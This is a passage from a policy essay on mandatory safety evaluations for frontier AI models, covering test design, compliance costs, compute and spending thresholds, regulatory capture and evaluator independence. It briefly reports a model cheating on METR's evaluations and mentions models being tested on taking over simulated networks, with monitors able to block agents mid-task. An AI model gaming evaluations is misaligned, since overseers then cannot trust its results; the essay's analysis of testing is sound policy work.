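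So imperfect tests still inform people, provided that nobody mistakes a report for a guarantee. An insurer or a security team can use a statement that a model failed 12 times to take over a particular network, with a given budget and no internet access, but not a certificate that the model is safe. Mistaking a report for a guarantee is most dangerous when a pass also brings legal protection, as in Ball's plan for private certification, because the developer then has less to lose from a risk that the test missed.

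### What a sound mandate would need

Mandatory evaluations should cover a short list of severe threats that evaluators can test for, beginning with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. They should apply to the developers of the most capable models, including models used only internally. Congress shouldn't write the tests into the statute. If it had chosen The Last Ones in April, the test would soon have been outdated, because UK AISI already expected networks without defences, like that one, to become too easy.

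Testing should begin before a developer gives a powerful model broad access to its internal systems, and finish before public release. A 30-day limit on government testing looks workable if the test already exists. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so a dozen such runs would cost roughly $5,000 and take about three weeks in sequence or a couple of days in parallel. But Zero Energy took five months to build, so evaluators need permanent staff and funding to prepare tests for models that don't exist yet.

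Evaluators would also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, enough computing power to get its best performance, and records of the developer's own tests and incidents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version with fewer restrictions and could read the model's raw reasoning. Evaluators with this much access should have to meet security standards. After its incident, UK AISI decided to require staff to justify internet access for each test, and began adding monitoring that can block an agent while it is working.

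One test per model isn't enough, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show, but a full evaluation after every small change would be excessive. A developer could run a quick set of tests on each important new version and repeat the full evaluation if the results rose by a set amount or several months had passed. A serious incident should also lead to a new test, because it may show evaluators something they hadn't thought to look for.

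Somebody also has to decide what will happen after a bad result, preferably before anyone has seen it. METR suggested in 2025 that the government should prepare to require stronger security and internal controls once a model's abilities passed a threshold. OpenAI already ties its own safeguards to such thresholds. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI treats Sol as "High" in both cyber and biological risk and adds protections to match. A law could also tie safeguards to thresholds without creating a general power to refuse release. If a model took over a hardened network, the law could require the developer to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted users and show that the limits worked. METR's trouble with Sol is a reason to base such rules on several kinds of evidence and to settle in advance how to count cheating.

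The results also have to reach the people who need them in time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, so the release may have been reasonable. But the NCSC gave its public advice only when the results came out. That advice included fixing weaknesses within hours and treating risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A mandate could require a warning to hospitals, utilities and other defenders before a model goes on sale.

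## Whether the cost of compliance protects large firms

Much of the cost of building tests, guarding a model while outsiders examine it and keeping records is the same whether a developer earns $50 million a year or $50 billion. A rule that requires this work can therefore favour large firms. An opinion article in Townhall argued in September 2026 that rules only the largest labs could afford would turn today's leaders into "permanently protected incumbents". Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the firms already selling it. He blames lobbying for some of this, but a fixed cost would favour large firms even without lobbying.

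### A fixed cost, with and without an exemption

Suppose that obeying a testing law has a fixed cost F, plus a cost that grows with the business and comes to a share v of revenue R. The burden as a share of revenue is

F/R + v

The second term is the same for everyone, so only the fixed part puts small firms at a disadvantage. If F is $5 million a year (an invented figure), it weighs on firms like this:

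| Yearly revenue | Fixed cost, no exemption | Fixed cost, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | None |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If each firm's profit is a tenth of its revenue, the cost of compliance would take all of the smallest firm's profit and a thousandth of the largest firm's. An exemption like the one in the last column, which resembles the revenue threshold for the heavier duties in California and New York, spares the firms that would lose the largest share of their profit.

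A revenue threshold also gives a firm just below it a reason to stay there, though this does little harm as long as compliance is cheap. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and the firm keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue. Growing from just under $500 million to $525 million would add $5 million in profit before compliance costs, and compliance would use up all of it. But a company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in under four weeks, so it would be unlikely to stop growing to avoid the law. If compliance cost $50 million a year, the range would extend to $750 million, and the same company would take seven months to pass through it.

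A company might also split itself in two to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and so few companies build frontier models that the split would be obvious.

### Europe's privacy law

The best-known evidence on compliance costs in the technology industry comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from Google to the maker of one small app.

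Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. No complete list of apps existed, so they started with a partial one and searched for similar apps until they found only newly released ones. They then checked every app each quarter. New apps often took months to show up, which could have made recent entry look too low, so they compared each quarter's new apps at the same age.

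When the EU's data protection law took effect, over a third of the available apps left the store, and the entry of new ones fell by 47%. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. A developer launches an app only if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, so a higher cost removes the apps that look least promising. Because developers predict success badly, the law also prevented many apps that would have become popular. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

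The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had built an app and decided not to launch it. The survey didn't include developers who had already left the business, so these figures may be too low.

The GDPR applied to almost every app maker, so the researchers had no good comparison group. Entry to Apple's store also fell by half, so a change in Google's policies probably wasn't the cause. A slowdown across the app market could have contributed, though. The law also made targeted advertising harder, which reduced what many developers could earn. A duty to test an AI model wouldn't reduce its developer's earnings unless the results delayed the model or put customers off.

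We can therefore learn little from the size of this effect about a rule for the largest AI developers. The lesson about unpredictable success is more useful, because nobody knows which AI start-up will matter in five years. An exemption protects start-ups by postponing the cost. Suppose it ends at $500 million in revenue, and a new company has a 5% chance of ever reaching that. Without the exemption, the company would need $5 million a year from the start. With it, the expected cost is at most $250,000 a year, because the company has only a 5% chance of ever having to pay, and would do so later, when it can afford to.

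#### Customers who prefer a large supplier

A small firm can also lose business because its customers worry about the law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. They visited each site repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be a French user.

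A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep large suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. In advertising, use fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25%. By the end of the year, both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the GDPR.

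Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers because those suppliers had better products or seemed less of a legal risk. It's hard to say why most of the effect faded. European regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. Websites had also been adding outside suppliers for years, which would have hidden part of any lasting loss. The study is good evidence of a sharp short-term effect but weak evidence about the long term.

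It is more relevant to AI than the app study, because an exemption wouldn't protect a small developer from pressure from its customers. A hospital choosing between two AI agents might ask each developer for an independent audit. The large developer already has one because the law requires it, so the small one must buy an audit or risk losing the sale. This pressure should be weaker than under the GDPR, since a website could itself be fined for the data it shared, whereas SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their duties on developers. Asking for evidence of safety may also simply be part of a hospital's job.

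A rule could affect exempt firms in other ways. Many small companies build products on open models that larger developers give away, and they would lose a free input if a law made those developers reluctant to publish weights. Companies that pay for a closed model might be charged more to cover the developer's compliance costs, though $5 million spread over $50 billion of revenue adds only one cent to a $100 bill. Congress could also lower the threshold later.

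### Medical devices

The American rules for medical devices are closer to a testing mandate than a privacy law is, because a company may have to prove things about its product before selling it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring out a new kind of high-risk device spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months more, in the approval process than the companies that followed. She estimates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Firms that were short of money were 25% to 52% less common among these pioneers than among the followers, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

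The delay seems to have happened mainly because neither the company nor the FDA knew what evidence would be good enough. The novelty of the technology explained very little of it. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants got through about 40% faster.

In AI, a delay like this might well hurt the incumbents. The first model with a dangerous new ability will usually come from one of the largest developers, and smaller companies will benefit from the tests that evaluators developed on that model. A small company would suffer if it built something so unusual that nobody knew how to apply the existing tests to it. Stern's result is a good reason to publish what a test has to show before making the test mandatory.

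Parker Rogers's 2023 study, which he summarized in a piece published by the Cato Institute, is stronger evidence that testing rules keep newcomers out. Rogers compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved into a class with lighter requirements against similar devices that it hadn't moved.

| Change in the rules | New firms entering | Established firms entering | Reported injuries and malfunctions |
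|---|---|---|---|
| Strict testing to moderate | Ten times as many | Four times as many | Some rates rose |
| Moderate testing to none | Three times as many | No change | Fell |

Supporters of a light testing duty should worry about the second row, because even moderate requirements kept new firms out while making no difference to established ones. Rogers thinks devices became safer without these requirements because companies had more reason to fear lawsuits. Safety improved most at larger firms, which fits Shavell's point that a firm with few assets has less to lose in court.

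The FDA chose which devices to deregulate and may have picked the ones where testing did the least good. These results also come from a requirement that newcomers had to meet before they could sell anything. They are a very good argument against applying an AI testing law to every developer, and a good one for an exemption, but they don't show what happens when only the largest firms have to comply.

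### What AI evaluations cost

A few figures from similar work give a rough idea of the cost, though none is an estimate for SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the FRONTIER Act or the EU's code of practice.

The lowest estimate is Scott Alexander's guess, made about SB 1047, that testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training. If testing cost a constant share of training, it would burden large and small developers in proportion to their training costs. But much of the work is no smaller for a smaller model. UK AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, regardless of which models it would test. If ten engineers worked on it and each cost $300,000 a year (invented figures again), the labor would cost $1.25 million. Using the finished network costs far less, at $429 for GPT-6 Astra's median successful run.

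CAISI's entire budget is much higher, at $15 million according to Third Way's memo. A company that only just counts as a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. Paying an amount equal to CAISI's budget every year would add 4.5% to that spending. It would add 0.45% for a company that only just counts as "very large" and 50% for a start-up spending $30 million a year.

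Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An extra 4.5% is annoying, but it would rarely determine whether a company that already needs $1 billion for development could compete. The price of computing power is probably a much bigger obstacle to competition at the frontier than the price of a test.

The cost to small developers also depends on who builds the test. Developers that have to build their own simulated networks each pay the fixed cost. If CAISI builds the networks and lets everybody use them, taxpayers pay that cost once, and a small developer pays only for its own runs and the staff to supervise them. Opponents of regulation won't like the larger government budget, but sharing the networks helps small competitors more than making each developer pay for its own.

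Waiting for a review could cost a small firm more than testing. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up that amount during a 30-day review, twice the yearly cost in the first example. A large developer would lose more in sales, but it could keep selling its older models. An order to stop development would be worse still because, as the opinion newsletter amuse on X points out, a small company's investors and engineers may leave before it wins its case.

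### Thresholds based on computing power

All this depends on the exemption continuing to cover the firms it was meant for. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is fixed in law, while the price of an operation keeps falling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a figure of about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which comes from a 2021 source, and assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many each year. On those assumptions, the computing for a training run that reaches the threshold would cost:

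| Threshold | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (United States) | $1 billion | $186 million | $35 million |
| 10²⁵ operations (European Union) | $100 million | $19 million | $3.5 million |

A law that covered only the largest firms in 2021 could cover ordinary start-ups by 2031. This is probably the best form of the argument that a compute threshold protects incumbents, because it could come true without any action by Congress.

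A fixed computing threshold can burden small firms, but it can also miss dangerous models as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues assume that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective as it was the year before. At that rate, a developer could match today's best model with a tenth of the computing in about two years and three months, and so stay well below the threshold.

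Even counting the operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. A developer near the threshold would choose whichever answer kept it below, and regulators might then audit its training to check, which would add another compliance cost without making anyone safer. The threshold also doesn't count the computing a model uses after training, when it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that worked this way, beat many frontier models at programming and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

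### Thresholds based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the list of the biggest spenders changes more slowly than the list of the best models. A small firm would also stay exempt no matter how cheap computing becomes.

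Spending is also a better measure than revenue. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing, and a revenue threshold would not cover it. But a fixed spending threshold can also become outdated as spending grows. Gundlach and colleagues use a past growth rate in computing investment of about 3.6 times a year for the leading models. At that rate, a company now spending $100 million would pass $1 billion in less than two years. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its figures, which would address this if they did so.

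A law could cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, regardless of size, but developers could then escape it by not testing their models. A size threshold applies regardless of what the developer knows about the model's abilities.

The weakness of any test based on the developer's size is that a small firm may build something dangerous. Gundlach and colleagues expect models with modest budgets to catch up with the best ones, because extra computing brings smaller and smaller improvements. They use this equation:

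L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Increasing the number of operations used to train a model from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ lowers its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.043. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.030, and the one after that by 0.021. A company that spends ten times as much as its competitor therefore gets a smaller lead as both use more computation, and cheaper chips and better algorithms help them both.

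Their data only partly support this. Models that were cheap to use caught up with the best on one well-known test, but the evidence about models that were cheap to train was inconclusive. They also warn that reinforcement learning may teach skills that go beyond predicting human text, and that a tiny advantage can decide a contest. Breaking into a defended network is such a contest, though UK AISI found leading open models only months behind closed ones at hacking.

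### A shortage of evaluators

A newcomer that can afford an audit may still be unable to get one. The X account amuse compares the FRONTIER Act's market for verifiers to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The largest companies would keep a scarce verifier on retainer while everyone else waited.

The newsletter acknowledges that the bill requires licensed verifiers only for very large developers. Suppose four verifiers can each produce three reports a year, and every very large developer needs two. Five developers would use 10 of the 12 reports, a sixth would take the last two, and a seventh would get none. The seventh would be a huge company by any ordinary standard, but it might be the only serious new competitor to the other six. The yearly audits could cause trouble for smaller companies, since they would apply to those with as little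 as $50 million in revenue if they had spent $1 billion on AI.

The effect of a shortage of evaluators depends on who suffers when an evaluation is late. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release its model without waiting for a report, but it might break the law if it couldn't find a verifier. The American AI Security Act would let the developer go ahead once the government missed its deadline, so a shortage would mostly harm safety.

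Congress could excuse a developer that had applied in time but found no evaluator available. Licensing evaluators well before the duty starts would also help. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the market for verifiers every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry. amuse on X calls this review useful but late, and suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take their evidence from one evaluator to another. Both would cost little and help newcomers.

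### When a threshold is a good answer

A spending threshold would meet most of the objection that compliance costs protect large firms, provided that the duty is modest, evaluators are available and dangerous models are expensive to build. The companies above the threshold could afford the tests, and most of those below it couldn't build the models that the tests are for. The newcomer in Townhall's example, buried in paperwork, wouldn't have to be tested until it had grown into a very large company, although some of its customers might still ask for an audit.

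The argument is much stronger against a duty on every developer, as the device evidence shows, and against a fixed compute threshold that nobody updates. It would also become stronger if small companies could build models capable of serious attacks, because Congress would then have to leave those models untested or impose the cost on the firms least able to afford it. Free public tests would reduce the harm to those firms, but they wouldn't help with developers who were abroad or ignored the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. They think society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models, if those risky models spread widely.

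## How regulatory capture bears on both sides

Compliance costs can favour large firms even if nobody intends it. Regulatory capture is more deliberate, with an industry steering regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Opponents of AI rules expect the largest developers to use safety laws against their competitors, while supporters expect the same companies to weaken those laws or stop Congress from passing any.

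### Why an industry can beat the public

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as a benefit that an industry gets from politicians in return for votes and money. A government can subsidise an industry, fix its prices, hold back substitutes for its products or keep out new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, hadn't let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Dickinson relies on this theory to argue that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

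A small group with a lot to gain often beats a large group whose members each have little to lose. Suppose a rule lets five companies charge 100 million customers an extra $10 a year. Each company gains $200 million a year, which can pay for a lot of lobbying. Each customer loses only $10, which is less than the value of the time it would take to read the bill and write to Congress about it. It is also much easier for five companies to agree on a plan than for 100 million customers.

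The same logic applies when an industry wants fewer rules. Suppose repealing a safety duty saves each of five companies $20 million a year but exposes each of 300 million people to an extra $1 in expected harm. The companies gain $100 million and the public loses $300 million, yet the companies may well win. Stigler's theory, which is usually cited against regulation, also predicts that industries will block rules the public needs.

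Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in a 1983 article why such deals often look respectable. Some American states banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they had no legal competition for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could take the bootleggers' money while using the Baptists' moral arguments to defend the law.

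In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguished capture that creates barriers to competitors from capture in which firms get officials to soften rules or stop enforcing them. They also insisted on measuring how severe the capture is, because an agency may do favours for an industry and still leave the public better off than it would be with no agency.

### Meat inspection and the Boeing 737 MAX

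Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy slaughterhouses. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest meat packers wanted wider federal inspection. They already had government inspectors in many of their plants, because foreign buyers demanded inspected meat, and the new law would put smaller competitors under similar rules. But the packers fought hard over the details, and they got rid of provisions in an early draft that would have made them pay for the inspectors and print the packing date on cans. So they used the law to burden their competitors and to protect themselves, though customers probably still got safer meat.

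The Boeing 737 MAX is a much clearer case of weakening. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020), Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, long enough to lose the plane. The committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

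Boeing already paid these employees' salaries, so nobody needed to bribe them. Capture can also be much cruder. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, describes how staff of the agency overseeing offshore drilling took gifts, and in some cases illegal payments, from oil companies. The Deepwater Horizon platform, which that agency supervised, exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers.

### Labs that ask for rules

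An article from R Street applies Yandle's theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that companies may share their worries, but argues that the resulting laws are still likely to favour the companies. It also argues that competition gives the companies a reason to want the government to hold back their rivals. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have traded the lead, with about ten more close behind.

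The easiest way for a company to capture regulation is to ask for a law that requires what it already does. The law costs the company little, and its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic has the opportunity to do this, since it tests its own models, publishes a safety policy and has written a bill for Congress that would require testing and outside review.

In a September post, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves. Townhall quotes him accusing them of wanting evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He said METR wasn't really independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If the companies refused to slow down until they got their preferred regulation, he wrote, it would look like blackmail and prove that they were after regulatory capture, or perhaps an election-season trick.

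Sacks has a point about competitors. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both exempt ordinary start-ups from outside reviews but would cover some companies that spend about $1 billion on AI and are still well behind the leaders. These companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders one day. But the FRONTIER Act keeps its harshest duties for the largest developers, so the leaders would bear the heaviest burden.

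Anthropic had faced a similar charge in October 2025, when Sacks accused it of using fear to capture regulation and of damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied in a public statement that hurting start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported the exemption for smaller developers in California's SB 53. His reply is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic would lose little if a start-up that trains a competing model failed.

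METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but that doesn't address Sacks's complaint about personal and financial ties. These ties are plausible because AI safety is a small field in which people move between companies, charities and evaluators. Sacks named no investor or employee in the post, so it is hard to judge how serious any such ties are.

METR's alarming findings about the leading labs don't prove that it is independent of Anthropic, because if Anthropic wants regulation, an evaluator that frightens Congress is useful to it. A better test is whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than it treats Google or OpenAI. In its early-2026 review, METR reached the same worrying conclusion about internal agents at all four companies it examined, including Anthropic, which is some evidence against favouritism.

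### Companies that fight them

The campaign against California's SB 1047 is the best-known case of the AI industry opposing regulation. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, August 2024) reported that no major AI company supported the bill, although the companies' leaders had often called for regulation. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also opposed the bill.

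Anthropic wrote in a letter that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, with much less enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener softened the bill, and Anthropic backed the final version. The letter is consistent with either a sincere effort to fix a clumsy bill or a successful effort to weaken it.

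The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill hardest. Its partners said developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm, an impossible task. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. The firm also said the shutdown requirement would kill open models, even after Wiener had amended it to exclude copies outside the developer's control. The firm claimed to speak for small companies, but it had invested in OpenAI, and one of its founders sat on Meta's board. Lovely clearly favours the bill, but anyone can check these claims against its text.

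#### The money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 the companies were also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that may raise unlimited money for election campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, largely from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races.

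Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The $190 million from the other two efforts is more than nine times as much. These figures are from the start of the election year and leave out other donors on both sides. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework, so its donors don't necessarily oppose every federal rule. Still, concerns about Anthropic's money in politics apply at least as much to the much larger sums on the other side.

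#### Safety research as an argument for waiting

Companies can also use safety work to prevent regulation. The legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing programs helped people get around copyright law, distinguished between technology that avoids an existing law and efforts, mainly lobbying, to influence future law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) draw on this distinction, and they think companies can use AI evaluations to influence future law.

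In their safety policies, AI companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but in letters to governments they describe the science as too young for firm rules. Writing about SB 1047, Amodei cited the science's "nascency" as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early, and OpenAI made the same argument in 2023. The companies then fund research to improve the science, which makes their voluntary policies look more serious while lawmakers continue to wait.

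Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless or that the companies are insincere. Tests for hacking already work fairly well, while tests for loss of control are much weaker. The science is young, which is a much stronger reason to let an agency update the tests than to let developers skip them, especially the tests for hacking.

Open models are a similar example. Google told the European Union that open-source software was critical to innovation and should fall outside the AI Act, and the final law exempted many open systems. This gave companies a reason to call their models open, even when people disputed the label, as they did with Meta's Llama. Some of the arguments for the exemption were good, but they had the same practical effect as ordinary lobbying.

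### How companies influence officials

For a broader view of the channels, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. The researchers didn't contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which methods mattered most in American AI policy:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
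|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, including which risks and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three interviews covered companies using AI policy against competitors, and one expert thought the idea made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another thought developers weren't trying to use policy this way because they had yet to sell their products successfully. That reason is out of date, since the leading developers now have large revenues to protect.

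The study is a good guide to what informed people were worried about, but 17 interviews can't show how often each method works. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn that alleging capture while people are still debating the rules may be premature and can confuse the debate. They also point out that some of the companies alleging it have interests of their own.

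In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) worries more about firms that use rules to enrich themselves. Metcalf sees enormous potential for this in AI safety and criticises several proposed remedies. A few large firms dominate the field, the subject is technical, and the stakes are high enough to justify strong powers. But an official who can't understand a model without the developer's help is just as vulnerable to a developer that wants the rules weakened, so Metcalf's warning isn't an argument for having no rules.

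*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats industry influence mainly as a threat to regulation. The researchers' group, AIAL, reports that they drew up 27 patterns of capture and found 249 matching cases in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international summits. The count shows that journalists often describe such behaviour, but not that it changed a law.

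#### What companies tell regulators in public

If companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their written submissions should contain a lot of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested this using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

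Companies don't seem to be overwhelming American regulators with citations, but they may not need to, because a chief executive who can meet an official privately doesn't have to cite anything. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that businesses had more influence than others on final rules. The paper concludes only that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone.

### What a company's support proves

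Industry support for a rule is weak evidence of regulatory capture, though many people infer capture from it directly. Suppose that half of all proposed rules would help the public and half would harm it, and that a company supports 60% of the harmful ones and 40% of the good ones, and opposes the rest. If the company supports a particular rule, the chance that the rule is harmful rises from 50% to 60%. If it opposes the rule, the chance that the rule is good rises by the same amount. Its support alone would justify 90% confidence that a rule is harmful only if the company were nine times as likely to support a harmful rule as a good one. These numbers are invented, but nobody has real ones that would justify much more confidence.

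Carpenter set a higher standard for proving capture. It requires a reasonable account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and action by the industry that was meant to cause the shift and could plausibly have done so. By this standard, the defeat of SB 1047 isn't proven capture either. The industry lobbied against the bill, but people still disagree about whether the bill was good, and Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing it. He may have been influenced by the lobbying or may have agreed with some of it.

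Some evidence would help to tell sincere support from self-interest:

- **Cost to the supporter.** A company that backs a duty it doesn't yet meet, or a penalty it might actually have to pay, is more believable than one that backs its current practice.
- **Private lobbying.** Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Congress could require them to publish the changes they request.
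- **Competitors.** If a company wants to keep small rivals out, it should oppose exemptions for them and free public tests.
- **Enforcement.** A sincere supporter should want a well-funded agency and evaluators it can't choose. A company that wants only the appearance of regulation will resist both.
- **Disinterested support.** A provision deserves more trust if people who gain nothing from it, including some who dislike the company, want it too.

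Anthropic's record on competitors is fairly good, since it supported the exemption in SB 53. Its record on enforcement is mixed. Its bill would require outside reviews but would make the government ask a judge before stopping a model. That limit would protect Anthropic, but it would also protect every other developer from a hostile administration, which many opponents of regulation should welcome.

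### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The best evidence on keeping evaluators honest comes from pollution audits in India. Factories in Gujarat had to get regular audits from private firms that they chose and paid themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

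Under the new system, factories couldn't choose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some factories, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the problem was mainly the incentive rather than a few bad auditors. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

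The economists tested the changes together, so the trial doesn't show which one mattered most. It does show that an outside audit can be nearly worthless if the firm under examination picks and pays the auditor. Several current and proposed arrangements for AI have the same weakness:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory |
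| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | Central fund |
| METR's tests | METR and the developer, by agreement | METR, with some help from developers |
| CAISI's tests | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | Federal government |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer |
| American AI Security Act | The statute names the NSA | Federal government |

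METR depends on developers for access, though not for fees. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that developers give METR early access to their models and computing credits. A developer that disliked a report could be slower to share its next model. CAISI also needs the developers' agreement, and Hatheway points out that it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A legal right to test would make both kinds of evaluator more independent, because developers could no longer refuse them.

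The FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers that access, along with a federal licence that could be revoked. But a very large developer would still hire its own verifier, which would want to keep the business. This looks uncomfortably like Gujarat's old system. R Street praises credit-rating agencies as an example of private governance that works, whereas Yew and Judge cite them as a warning, because banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The 2008 financial crisis makes the warning more convincing.

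#### Adapting the Gujarat system to AI

Shared payment would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund could pay evaluators a fixed rate. A developer would then have no way to reward a favorable report with another contract.

Random assignment is harder because there are only a handful of good AI evaluators, and some tests require security clearances. Congress could still require a random choice among the qualified evaluators. That would also restrain the government, since an official couldn't send a hostile evaluator to a company the president disliked. But if only two or three evaluators were qualified, a developer would soon know them all, and they would be aware of which companies might one day hire their staff.

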